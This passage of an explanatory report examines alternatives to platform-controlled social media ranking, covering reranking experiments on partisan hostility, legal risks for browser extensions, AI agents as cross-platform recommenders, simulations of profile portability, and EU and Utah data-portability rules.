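Piccardi's team used the method to test whether ranking affects how Americans feel about the other political party. *Science* published the experiment in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The details below come from an earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024).

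The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a desktop computer and whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. The experiment took place in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and lasted ten days for each person. For the first three days, the extension monitored the feeds without changing them.

A small classifier picked out political posts, and a GPT language model then checked each one for eight attitudes:

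- hostility to the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep away from the other side
- a biased view of political facts

A post that expressed at least four of these counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the feeds changed.

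The team ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed but removed none (Stanford, 2025). In the other, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds.

| | Hostile posts pushed down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
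| Posts moved per day for the median treated participant | 22 | about 5 |
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards, on a scale of 0 to 100 | +2.11 (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (95% interval −4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while using X, on a scale of 0 to 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Two points out of 100 is a small change. The researchers compare it with about three years' growth in hostility between American parties, but that comparison reflects how slowly the hostility has grown as much as how powerful ranking is. The intervals also allow for effects close to zero. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the warmer feelings lasted. The changes in anger did not show up in that survey.

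Still, participants did not know what the extension was doing, so they probably did not just give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. About three quarters said they had noticed no effect on their use of X. The extension's effect was similar for both parties, and time spent, likes and reposts did not change significantly.

The second experiment supports the critics of the Stanford middleware plan, who feared that partisan rankers would worsen political hostility. Seeing a few extra posts a day from their own side made readers feel colder towards the other side within a week. A commercial ranker that people chose because they enjoyed such posts could add far more of them.

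### Five algorithms on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a larger and longer study that tested five ranking algorithms. Three came from a competition in which researchers proposed algorithms that might improve political life and a panel of experts judged the entries. The other two were the study team's own, and Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded them. From September 2024 to February 2025, the team's extension changed participants' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds at the same time. The analysis covers 9,386 people, randomly assigned to one of the five algorithms or to the platforms' normal ranking.

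The main measure was affective polarisation, or how much better people feel about their own party than about the other. The researchers combined ratings of both parties with questions about having friends on the other side.

| Algorithm | What it did | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not statistically significant |
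| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not statistically significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not statistically significant |
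| Add News | Added news on the user's interests from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Across all five algorithms, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a new ranking would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person in the control group 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if ranking had no effect. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by 1.5 points, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own party.

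An effect this small could be a fluke, especially as the researchers tested ten outcomes. But all five estimates point in the same direction, and the result resembles that of Piccardi and colleagues. Earlier experiments run with Meta's cooperation had found no effect on polarisation from a chronological feed or from fewer posts by like-minded sources. Outside researchers could test changes that Meta had not, which is a good argument for allowing independent experiments.

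The new rankings reduced daily use per person by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X, at least on desktop computers. The outsiders who made the rankings had no access to X's data or its full stock of posts. So platforms aren't always right to object that outside ranking must hurt their business, although more time on a platform doesn't guarantee more revenue.

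However, users reported slightly worse experiences. The effect came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which brought in posts from accounts that people didn't follow. Add News was therefore among the best algorithms for reducing polarisation but among the worst for users' enjoyment. This is a problem for a market in which people choose their own ranker, because many might drop a feed that was good for them. Stray and colleagues can't tell how many would, since their participants didn't choose an algorithm.

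The researchers had hoped the feeds would also change well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party and support for political violence, but they found no effect on any of these. Such a ranking might achieve more if a platform adopted it for everyone, because writers would then have a reason to post differently, which an extension with a few thousand users doesn't give them.

### Unfollow Everything and the risk of a lawsuit

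An extension doesn't need the platform's cooperation, but the platform may still threaten its developer with legal action. Louis Barclay, a British developer, made an extension called Unfollow Everything, which unfollowed all of a user's Facebook friends, groups and pages. This emptied the user's feed without removing any friends. In 2021 Facebook sent Barclay a cease-and-desist letter and banned him for life, and he withdrew the tool for fear of being sued, according to Fortune (2024).

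Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a new version and study how it affected people who volunteered their data. In May 2024 the Knight First Amendment Institute sued Meta on his behalf. He asked a federal court in California to declare that Meta could not hold him liable on any of three grounds:

- **Breach of contract.** Facebook's terms of service restrict automated use of the site, and everyone with an account accepts them.
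- **The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.** This federal law punishes unauthorised access to computers. Its main targets are hackers, but companies also use it against people who collect data from their websites.
- **California's Computer Data Access and Fraud Act.** This is a state law with a similar purpose.

Zuckerman's main argument relied on Section 230(c)(2)(B) of the Communications Decency Act, which, as the Knight Institute explained, protects people who supply tools for restricting access to objectionable material. This provision is separate from the better-known part of Section 230 that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. The digital rights group EFF argued in its *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024) that Congress meant to protect technology that gives users control, including Unfollow Everything 2.0.

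This provision would probably apply more readily to some extensions than to others. Hiding a post clearly restricts access to it, and pushing it far down the feed arguably does too. Adding news articles is much harder to describe as a restriction.

The court never reached these questions. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley (2024) dismissed *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* on 22 November 2024 because there was no concrete dispute yet. Zuckerman had a design but no working code, and planned to finish the tool within six weeks of a favourable ruling. Meta had never contacted him about it. Corley wrote that "the dispute must be about *this* tool, not *a* tool", and did not accept Meta's letter to Barclay as a threat to Zuckerman.

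The dismissal was without prejudice, so Zuckerman could sue again once he had built the extension. The Knight Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* page now lists the case as concluded and says he has not released the tool. The judge's reasoning is understandable, since the details of the code could affect the outcome. But it means developers must pay to build the software before they can find out whether they may use it.

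An August 2026 ruling may add to developers' legal costs. MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court for California and other western states described Section 230 as a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued. The case was about platforms rather than extensions, but if courts take the same view of toolmakers, a developer with a good defence could still face years of legal bills before winning.

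An extension that only rearranges posts may be legally safer than Unfollow Everything, which changes the user's account on Facebook's servers. Isaac Brickman's *A Taxonomy of Middleware* similarly distinguishes tools that change what users see from tools that send instructions to a platform. It cites a German lawsuit by the publisher Axel Springer against the maker of Adblock Plus. A lower court dismissed the suit, partly because the ad blocker changed only how the page appeared and users had installed it themselves. The dispute continued after that ruling, and German copyright law is a poor guide to how an American court would rule on terms of service.

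### Phones

Extensions work because a browser is a separate program from the website it displays, and users can add software to it. On a phone, most people use the platform's own app, which fetches, arranges and displays the posts. The phone's operating system keeps other programs from interfering with the app, so an extension can't rearrange the posts.

This excludes most social media use, as Stray and colleagues acknowledge. It also made recruitment harder for Piccardi and colleagues. On one of their two survey services, 4,293 people started the screening but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X, mainly because the others had the wrong device or browser. A company selling ranking would lose potential customers for the same reason.

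Phone users could open the platform's website in a mobile browser that supports extensions, but they would have to give up the app. They could also replace the app with one like Grayjay, one of Brickman's examples, which combines feeds from several services without asking the platforms for permission. Platforms could block such an app, as Twitter blocked Tweetbot, and the app may also deprive creators of advertising income.

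### Agents that know more than one platform

Personal AI agents could get around some of these limits. An agent is a program that uses a language model to read files, search websites and act for its user. It could look for suitable products, videos or articles on several platforms instead of rearranging the posts on one.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* that only users can bring all their data together. Amazon knows what someone buys but not what they watch on YouTube, and neither Amazon nor YouTube knows whether a laptop is a gift. Competitors have little reason to share such data. Users can download their own data, but the files are huge and in different formats, and hardly anyone could use them before language models could read them.

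The researchers tested this with 15 people and agents built on Anthropic's Claude Code. In each of 351 tests, the agent read a year of a participant's history, then ranked a list that mixed the products the person bought in the next three months with 40 others. The agent did this once with Amazon data alone and once with Google searches and YouTube history added.

| Measure | Amazon data only | With Google data |
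|---|---|---|
| Tests with at least one actual purchase in the top five | 86.6% | 90.0% |
| Share of actual purchases that made the top five | 60.1% | 63.9% |

If each test counts equally, the extra data turned about 12 failures into successes, a modest gain that still removed a quarter of the failures. The study left out the last week of Google data because people might have searched for the item they were about to buy, which would have given away the answer.

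The comparison does not show that a personal agent can outperform Amazon, because both versions used the same kind of agent and neither had Amazon's records of what millions of similar customers bought. Choosing from a short list is also much easier than finding a product in Amazon's whole catalogue. Wang and colleagues expect platforms to keep doing that first search, with the agent making the final choice. Like a browser extension, the agent would then be limited to what a platform returns, although it could ask several platforms instead of one.

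### When platforms compete for the agent

*The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tsinghua University and the Chinese platform company Tencent, simulated what might happen next. Language models played shoppers, agents and competing platforms, and the products were musical instruments, video games and sports equipment from Amazon reviews.

In each round, a shopper tells the agent what they want. Every platform offers one product from its own catalogue, with an explanation of why it suits the shopper. The agent ranks the offers and returns a shortlist, and the shopper either buys something from it or buys nothing. The researchers built each request around a product that a real customer had rated highly, then checked which of these stages that product reached.

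The right product was among the candidates in about a fifth of the rounds when the shopper had to choose a platform first, and in nearly nine tenths when the agent queried every platform. This is the main attraction of such agents, because otherwise a product listed only on a platform the shopper had not chosen could not be recommended.

Adding more platforms made the right product more likely to be offered, but less likely to reach the shortlist or be bought. Longer shortlists made it more likely to appear on them, though mostly in the lower positions, and hardly changed what people bought.

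Platforms could also raise their products' rankings by overselling them. Some of the simulated platforms praised their products confidently and played down the drawbacks, without inventing any features. They made a third of the offers but took 73–78% of the first places. This worked partly because the agent had data only on its own user. It had no record of what similar people had liked, so it relied on general knowledge and on the platforms' descriptions.

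In another version, the agent recorded whether each platform's earlier claims had matched the shopper's experience. The boastful platforms' share of first places dropped to 36–41%, close to their share of the offers, and shoppers bought the right product more often. Real shoppers may be harder to satisfy than simulated ones, and real platforms would adapt their sales pitches. Still, the experiment strongly supports having agents check platforms' claims.

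Such notes take time to collect. If someone buys two things a month, spread evenly over ten platforms, the agent has only one purchase from each platform to learn from after five months. It would learn much faster from the purchases of all its maker's customers, but the maker would then need to pool their records, which would recreate the data loop that protects large platforms.

### The agent's maker as the new platform

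An AI agent combines data and ranking more completely than any single platform does when it reads a user's shopping, search and viewing history and decides what they see. Whether this creates a new form of lock-in depends largely on where the user's profile is kept.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the exported files stayed on the participants' computers. Participants could have given the same files to another company's agent, so Anthropic supplied the ranking without gaining exclusive control of the data. If users instead let an agent build a memory on its maker's servers, they may have trouble switching, because a rival agent would have to start without that memory unless the maker let users take it with them. The memory could include things no shop can export, such as why they bought a laptop.

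Storing the files on the user's computer doesn't fully protect privacy either. Claude's models run in data centres, so the agent has to send them any data they process. The researchers first removed or obscured sensitive details, but film ratings alone were enough to identify Netflix subscribers, and a combined record of someone's purchases, searches and videos is probably even more distinctive. A model that ran entirely on the user's computer would be safer.

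People may find it easier to switch agents than social networks. An agent is useful even if the user's friends don't use it, and a user can give two agents the same request and compare the answers.

Some of the companies best placed to offer agents already hold the data, though. Google lets users connect Gmail, Photos, Search and Maps to its Gemini assistant, and Apple promotes an assistant that draws on messages, emails, photos and calendars. A rival that depends on downloaded files gets a copy that immediately starts to go out of date. Unless rivals get equally fresh data, Google's agent will have more information about a Google user than theirs, however good their models are.

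## Models of a market in which users choose their recommender

No large platform lets its users choose among rival recommenders under different data rules. Researchers have therefore built models of such a market to study whether it matters if users' profiles move with them when they can switch recommenders freely.

### A simulated market

Buhayh, McKinnie and Burke (2025), in *Decoupled Recommender Systems*, introduced a simulation called SMORES. It has consumers, who receive recommendations, providers such as film studios, who supply the items, and recommenders, which choose what each consumer sees. In later versions it works roughly like this:

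1. Each consumer has fixed tastes, one number per genre, calculated from a real person's ratings.
2. Every day the consumer's recommender shows a short list. The program scores the list by how well the items' genres match the consumer's tastes.
3. The consumer clicks on an item, usually one that matches well. The click goes into the consumer's profile and earns the provider credit.
4. The program updates the consumer's satisfaction, called utility:

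   new utility = (2 × old utility + today's score) ÷ 3

5. After a few days, which make up a cycle, a consumer whose utility is below 0.2 considers the other recommender. They switch if it has served them better, or, in one version, if they haven't tried it yet.

Suppose a consumer's utility is 0.24 and the lists start scoring only 0.12. Utility falls to 0.20 after one day, 0.173 after two and 0.156 after three. If a cycle lasts three days, the consumer is then ready to leave.

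There are two recommenders, a general one that can recommend anything and a niche one that recommends only items in a single genre. Everybody starts with the general one.

The first SMORES paper used Westerns as the niche. Fans of Westerns did much better once they had their own recommender, and other consumers did slightly worse. This result was nearly inevitable because the researchers had multiplied the fans' taste for Westerns by four and cut everyone else's to a quarter.

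McKinnie, Canel and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness for niche users and providers*, ran a more convincing test with horror films. They counted users as horror fans if they had rated horror above every other genre, as 1.47% of about 6,000 users had. When users could choose their recommender, the fans who switched never went back. The fans' average utility rose from 0.246 to between 0.501 and 0.525, depending on the data rule, while utility for everyone else stayed close to 0.41 or 0.42.

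### Four rules for profiles

McKinnie and colleagues found that data rules made little difference to consumers, but did not repeat the runs to separate small effects from chance. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (Buhayh, Canel and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four rules much more thoroughly.

| Rule | Does the new recommender get the old profile? | Does the old recommender keep it? |
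|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-specific | No | Yes |
| Cold start | No | No |
| User ownership | Yes | No |
| Universal profile | Yes | Yes |

The algorithm-specific rule resembles today's market, in which companies guard their data. It differs from the cold start rule mainly for users who return to a recommender they had left, because that recommender still has their old profile. User ownership roughly combines the EU's rights to move one's data and to have it deleted. A universal profile amounts to one database that all recommenders share.

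In each of three datasets, the researchers chose the niche from the genres with middling demand, picking the one whose supply least matched its demand.

| Dataset | Consumers | Niche genre | Consumers who prefer it | Share of items in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 10M (films) | 47,899 | Romance | 329 | 17% |
| Goodreads (books) | 7,723 | Fantasy and paranormal | 523 | 33% |
| Amazon (video games) | 16,160 | Platformers, or run-and-jump games | 321 | 6% |

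They also tried three common ranking methods:

- ItemKNN finds items that the same people clicked on. Someone who clicked on one film gets its closest neighbours.
- Alternating least squares (ALS) describes every person and item with a short list of numbers, then adjusts the numbers until they reproduce the record of clicks as well as possible.
- Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR) uses similar lists of numbers, but adjusts them so that the items a person clicked on rank above the ones they didn't.

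Three datasets, three methods and four rules make 36 scenarios. The researchers ran each scenario five times, and each run lasted ten three-day cycles, with no switching in the first two. They averaged utility over the last five cycles and compared it with a baseline in which only the general recommender existed.

### Many small losses and a few large gains

Niche consumers did better than the baseline in 35 of the 36 scenarios, with changes from −4.2% to +192.2%. General consumers did better in only seven, with changes from −26.4% to +3.9%. Each cell in the table below gives the range across the three ranking methods, except in the last column, where the range covers all datasets and methods.

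| Rule | Niche, films | Niche, books | Niche, games | General consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-specific | +2.8% to +46.5% | +2.6% to +7.1% | +46.8% to +192.2% | −3.4% to +0.4% |
| Cold start | +7.3% to +46.5% | +1.0% to +6.0% | +52.3% to +192.2% | −17.5% to +1.0% |
| User ownership | −4.2% to +11.4% | +2.8% to +6.4% | +26.9% to +30.2% | −26.4% to +3.9% |
| Universal profile | +5.6% to +11.0% | +2.0% to +6.7% | +22.2% to +27.5% | −12.5% to +1.6% |

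The percentages don't show how few people were in the niche. In the most impressive result, for video games with ItemKNN under the algorithm-specific rule, the 321 fans of platformers gained 0.199 in utility each, or 64 in total. The other 15,839 consumers lost only 0.006 each, but their losses added up to 95. Choice made the market fairer to people with unusual tastes but lowered total utility.

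Much of that loss may be an artifact of the simulation. In an interview on Data Skeptic's *Niche vs Mainstream*, Anas Buhayh explained that simulated users don't know what the niche recommender is for. Comedy fans can join a horror recommender, be dissatisfied for a while and lower the average. A real service would have a name and a description, so most comedy fans would never join it.

The surprise in the table is that niche consumers generally did best when their profiles did not follow them. The clearest case is films ranked with ItemKNN. Romance fans had a utility of 0.146 at baseline. It rose to 0.214 under both rules that stop a profile from moving:

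(0.214 − 0.146) ÷ 0.146 ≈ +47%

When users carried their profiles with them, it fell to 0.140:

(0.140 − 0.146) ÷ 0.146 ≈ −4%

A universal profile gave 0.157, a gain of about 7%. So with this method, nearly all the benefit of having a romance recommender disappeared once it received people's earlier clicks.

### How extra data can hurt

Buhayh and colleagues attribute this to noise. When profiles can't move, the romance recommender learns only from clicks on romances, because it shows nothing else. When users can bring their profiles, it also learns from visitors' histories, which are full of thrillers and cartoons. If only 5% of general consumers try the romance recommender, that adds about 2,400 people, seven times the number of romance fans. Their clicks then affect which films it treats as similar, and its recommendations drift towards romances with mainstream appeal. ItemKNN suffers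 most because it extrapolates from individual profiles. On Goodreads, niche and general readers have similar tastes, so the visitors' data do little harm.

This seems plausible, but the researchers didn't test it directly, for example by removing the visitors' profiles and rerunning the simulation. The effect also depends heavily on the ranking method. Averaged over all datasets and methods, niche consumers gained 41% when profiles stayed behind and 12% when profiles moved. Without ItemKNN, the gains were 21% and 13%. For films, the gains under the other two methods were almost the same whether profiles stayed or moved.

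Several assumptions probably make imported profiles look worse than they would be in practice. One is that consumers consider switching when their utility is below a threshold of 0.2. General consumers in the film dataset averaged only about 0.12 at baseline, so the typical one was always dissatisfied enough to consider switching. Utilities were much higher in the study by McKinnie and colleagues, so the same threshold left the typical consumer content.

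The profiles were also small. The simulation lasted 30 days and consumers chose about one item a day, so no profile could contain more than about 30 clicks, whereas a heavy TikTok user has a record of hundreds of thousands of videos. Utility also measured only whether the genres matched. A long history is useful largely because it helps a recommender predict which romances a particular person will love or hate, and the simulation didn't measure that benefit.

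Users also reveal a lot about themselves by choosing a niche recommender. Choosing the romance service, for example, reveals the most important thing in their profile. A second general recommender wouldn't learn this from being chosen, and the study doesn't include one. The results therefore apply better to a topical feed, like most of Bluesky's custom feeds, than to a company that wants to replace X's whole ranking.

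Finally, the simulated recommender trains on everything it receives. A real one could use a newcomer's history only for that person's recommendations, or import only the clicks on romances. Buhayh and colleagues recommend this selectivity. They still support users' right to move and delete their data, which doesn't oblige the new service to train on everything a user brings.

The results for providers vary too much to favour any rule. Changes in niche providers' clicks ranged from −63.2% to +356.9%, and both extremes came from the film dataset under the same rule, universal profiles. Only 18 of the 1,950 studios counted as niche, so a few popular films could change the average substantially. General providers lost clicks in all but two scenarios, by up to 34.7%, and some of those clicks had come from niche consumers who previously had no alternative.

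Buhayh and colleagues conclude that a lack of portability may not be a "deal breaker" for middleware, and that there may be no reason to wait for platforms to cooperate on it. The first conclusion seems right for niche services. But every recommender in the simulation can draw on the platform's catalogue, whereas a real ranking company needs the platform's cooperation to get the posts, even if it can do without the profiles.

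### Competition with separate or shared data

In SMORES, users can switch recommenders, but what each recommender does is fixed. In the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, which illustrated the data loop earlier, the two platforms also choose their algorithms to attract users. The model can therefore be used to study whether competition forces platforms to serve users well.

Competition for a single user pushes both platforms to offer the best algorithm, because if one offers anything less, the other can offer a better one and win the user. With many users, the outcome depends on who has the data.

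Suppose the best algorithm gives each user a benefit of 6 if it learns from one person's data and 9 if it learns from everybody's. These figures are invented, but the results follow from the model. If each platform keeps its own data, any level between 6 and 9 can be stable. A platform that gives everybody 6 keeps all its users, since a person who leaves alone can't get more than 6 elsewhere. A platform that starts at 9 can also keep everyone, but competition doesn't push it there. A low level is especially likely when one company enters first, because it already has all the users when its rival arrives.

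Shared data remove that advantage, but they also lead to the shortage of experiments mentioned earlier. Imagine a new kind of video that is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 to viewers, while the familiar kind is worth 6. A test viewing is worth 5 on average, so it costs the viewer 1. Suppose 100 test viewings reveal which it is, and each of 100 users will watch ten more videos afterwards. If the new kind is good, they gain 4 on each video:

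10 videos × ½ × 4 = 20 per user, on average

If every user goes through one test, each has a net gain of 19. But a user who skips the test while the others do theirs gains almost 20. A platform can therefore attract users by promising fewer tests and relying on its rival's data, and the rival has to do the same.

In Jagadeesan and colleagues' main example, sharing leads to a single outcome strictly between the two extremes, perhaps 7.5 on the scale above.

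| | Benefit to each user | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data | Anywhere from 6 to 9 | A large user base makes up for a poor algorithm |
| Shared data | In between, for example 7.5 | Platforms experiment too little |

Whether sharing data helps depends on where the market would otherwise end up. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, keeping data separate and steering the market to its best outcome would be even better than sharing, but they don't describe how a regulator could do the steering. If a dominant platform is already relying on its data advantage instead of working to improve its recommendations, sharing looks like the safer choice.

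The two models seem to conflict on whether more data helps. In SMORES, other people's profiles can make recommendations worse, while Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that more data never hurt. The models differ mainly because Jagadeesan and colleagues give all users the same tastes, so one person's reaction is informative about everybody, whereas SMORES divides people into groups with different tastes. Pooled data should therefore help most with questions that have similar answers for many people, such as whether a video is any good, and least with serving a small group whose data would be outweighed by the majority's.

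### Revenue, judgment and friends

Neither model includes what a platform earns from its ranking. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that a platform's only goal is to have as many users as possible, though they note that advertising could pull it towards the worse outcomes. The 2026 SMORES study leaves out the platform's interests altogether. Buhayh told Data Skeptic that platforms that mainly want to show people more advertisements would probably not want outside algorithms.

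In a newer model, from *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), platforms have a reason to mislead. The market is like the one that Hong and colleagues simulated, in which platforms make offers to a user's AI agent. If the agent doesn't check their claims, one stable outcome is that every platform describes its offer as perfect, so the agent has to pick at random. Suppose a user's old platform offers something worth 0.7, and three others offer 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. A random choice is worth 0.5 on average, so the user was better off with only the old platform.

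Checking past claims helps, as it did in the earlier simulation, but in this model the number of purchases needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. In a simulation based on Amazon data, agents that made such checks still left users worse off on average than if they had stayed on their original platform.

SMORES and the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues also assume that users can tell which recommender serves them better. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tested this assumption with 284 people who chose from lists of lotteries paying up to $10. One recommender ranked the lotteries by the participant's attitude to risk. The other also favoured lotteries that were cheap for the "platform" to provide, and it cost participants an average of 70 cents in expected winnings per choice.

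After ten rounds with each recommender, participants could pay to improve their chances of using the one they preferred for ten more rounds. On average they paid 14 cents for the better recommender, but the amount was only weakly related to how much it had helped them. Their gains, the time they saved and the order in which they saw the recommenders together explained only about 3% of the differences in payment.

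That is a problem for a market that relies on users to punish poor ranking. Participants did notice some difference, since they took the top item about 45% of the time with the better recommender and 21% with the biased one. A real market could also supply descriptions or reviews, which participants did not have. But lotteries have clear odds, and it is much harder to judge what a news feed has left out.

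Social ties are missing too, and they would change what data sharing can achieve. Let F(n) be the benefit of being on a network with n people, apart from any improvement in recommendations. The earlier condition for nobody to leave an incumbent with N users then becomes

R_A(N) + F(N) ≥ R_B(1) + F(1)

Sharing data raises the rival's R_B(1) to roughly what it could offer with everyone's data, but the gap between F(N) and F(1) remains. On a service like Facebook, that gap could be enough to keep people from switching. If the rival ranks posts on the incumbent's own network, its users keep their friends, so F(N) appears on both sides and cancels out. The rival then has to overcome only the difference in recommendations.

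## Laws that let users take their data with them: the EU and Utah

In a simulation, a user's profile can move freely to a new recommender. People in the European Union have a limited version of this ability under Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest platforms. Utah passed the first American law of this kind for social media in 2025. These laws let users take data out of a platform, but don't require the platform to let anyone else rank its feed.

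### What Article 20 covers

Since May 2018, Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right to receive data about themselves in a machine-readable format and pass it to another company. They can also have the first company send it directly to the second, where this is technically feasible. The right covers only data that the person "provided" and that the company processes with software, with the person's consent or a contract as the legal basis.

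In their 2017 guidelines, European data protection authorities interpreted "provided" data to include what a service observes, such as a search history or the heart rate from a fitness tracker, as well as what people type or upload. Likes, clicks and viewing history are therefore portable, and without them a recommender would get very little from an export. Portability doesn't cover the conclusions a company draws from this data, such as a prediction that someone is about to buy a house. The person can usually ask to see these conclusions under a separate right of access, but the company needn't supply them in a form that another program can use.

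This omission probably hurts a new recommender less than it seems to, because a company that has the clicks can draw its own conclusions from them. Much of what a modern recommender infers about a person is a list of numbers, like those X uses to match users with posts, which are meaningless outside the model that produced them. The bigger limitation is that an export covers only one person, while predictions depend on how a large number of other people reacted to the same items.

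Article 20 is also slow. A company normally has a month to answer a request, which is soon enough for transferring old photos but too late for ranking today's news.

Few people use the GDPR's right to data portability. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), a nonprofit that grew out of the 2018 Data Transfer Project, promotes portability and builds tools for it. According to DTI's *Let’s Talk About Utah* (2025), experts regard portability as the least used of the GDPR's data rights. When the article's author asked acquaintances about it, the most common answer was that it had never occurred to them that they should be able to move their data.

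### Real time in the law, daily in practice

Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) has applied since March 2024. It requires gatekeepers, the companies that the EU has designated under the Act, to provide "continuous and real-time access" to data that users supply or generate through their activity. Access is free, and users can authorise an outside company to receive the data for them.

Article 6(9) covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn and YouTube, along with services such as Google Search and Amazon's marketplace, but not X, Reddit, Spotify or Netflix. Facebook's owner, Meta, is therefore the only company bound by the rule among those that opened their data to outsiders and later closed it.

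Gatekeepers have mostly complied by building new APIs or extending existing ones made for the GDPR. Users can download or transfer their posts and likes from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, their purchases from Amazon and their searches from Google. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) describes two improvements from 2025. Google began letting users make a single request and then receive new data daily, weekly or monthly. Meta merged its separate tools for downloading and transferring data.

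Meta's users can now schedule repeated data transfers, as often as daily, for up to three years, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026). Daily transfers are a big improvement on a monthly wait, but they aren't real time. If someone watches election videos on Monday evening, a recommender that relies on a daily file may not receive that data until Tuesday, while the platform's own recommender can react to the next swipe.

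By April 2026, the Commission had opened seven investigations into breaches of the DMA, but none concerned Article 6(9). It has instead relied on negotiation to address this gap.

Companies and campaigners who answered the Commission's consultation asked for clearer guidance, better portability tools and more neutral screens for users deciding whether to share their data. Some also complained of dark patterns, meaning designs that steer people away from a choice. The Commission worries that gatekeepers may use "fallacious privacy and security arguments" to avoid complying. It drafted guidelines with the EU's data protection authorities in 2025, partly to prevent this, and planned to finish them in 2026.

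### Forty companies, and no obvious rival feed

More than 40 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, have built on the new portability tools, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The Commission presents this as an early success, and it is a reasonable start for a rule that was two years old.

The number of users is less impressive, at "thousands" across all the gatekeepers, according to the staff document. The DMA's usual threshold for designating a service is 45 million monthly users in the EU, so even 50,000 people would be only one in 900 users of a single service of that size.

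Many Europeans care what happens to their data. Another DMA rule requires gatekeepers to ask users before combining their data across services. At some gatekeepers more than 45% of users have refused, and for some of the requests refusals reached 90%. But those users were shown a prompt they had to answer. Users have to find an export tool themselves in a settings menu, and it's useful only if there is somewhere good to take the data.

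The Commission names five of the companies: DataPods, Gener8, Hoda, the Smart Data Donation Service and Fabric. It describes only Fabric, which turns people's exports into "meaningful context" that they can share with other apps and AI agents. This is close to what an outside recommender needs, but Fabric supplies the profile and does not make recommendations itself. The Commission mentions no company that uses the tools to rank posts or videos. Some of the forty may do so, but none has become a prominent example of what Article 6(9) can achieve.

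The Commission's better examples of switching involve phones and browsers. Apple and Google are building a tool that moves messages, photos, passwords and app data between iPhones and Android phones, and Apple now lets people take their Safari bookmarks and history to another browser. A new phone can do almost everything with those files that the old one did, but a new recommender can do far less with an exported viewing history.

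### What one person's export is worth

Suppose Noor has watched TikTok for an hour a day for the past four months and wants to try a new video app. TikTok's export gives a date, a time and a link for each video she watched. Here is an invented extract, with the subjects filled in by following the links and the last column calculated from the times.

| Time | Subject of the video | Seconds until the next one |
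|---|---|---|
| 20:14:03 | Baking bread | 3 |
| 20:14:06 | Repairing a bicycle | 48 |
| 20:14:54 | Football highlights | 4 |
| 20:14:58 | A bicycle race | 71 |

The gaps between entries give a good idea of how long Noor watched each video, which the file doesn't record. She skipped the bread and football videos but stayed to watch the bicycles. The gaps overstate her viewing time when she puts her phone down. They also don't show whether she finished a video, since 48 seconds may be all of a short one or the beginning of a long one.

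At 20 seconds a video, four months come to roughly 20,000 videos. If the new app can collect their captions, a language model can sort them all by subject. At the prices assumed earlier for the imaginary ranking company, this costs:

20,000 × 60 tokens = 1.2 million tokens, or about 12 cents

The rest of the export helps too.

| In the export | What the new app can do | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
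| Videos watched | Estimate which subjects hold Noor's attention | The videos themselves, and any sign of what she'd think of videos TikTok never showed her |
| Likes, saved videos and comments | Identify clear favourites | Other viewers' reactions to the same videos |
| Searches | Notice new interests, such as a trip to Portugal | Whether she found what she wanted |
| Accounts she follows | Look for the same creators in its own catalogue | The creators who post only on TikTok |

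So the export largely solves Noor's cold start. She can see bicycle videos instead of dance routines on the first evening. But the app can't identify which of its thousand bicycle videos are good without other people's reactions.

It could ask all its customers to import their histories, then look for people who watched the same videos, much as Bluesky's For You feed does with likes. Suppose TikTok has a billion videos and each customer has watched a random 20,000 of them. On average, two customers have this many in common:

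20,000 × 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.4 videos

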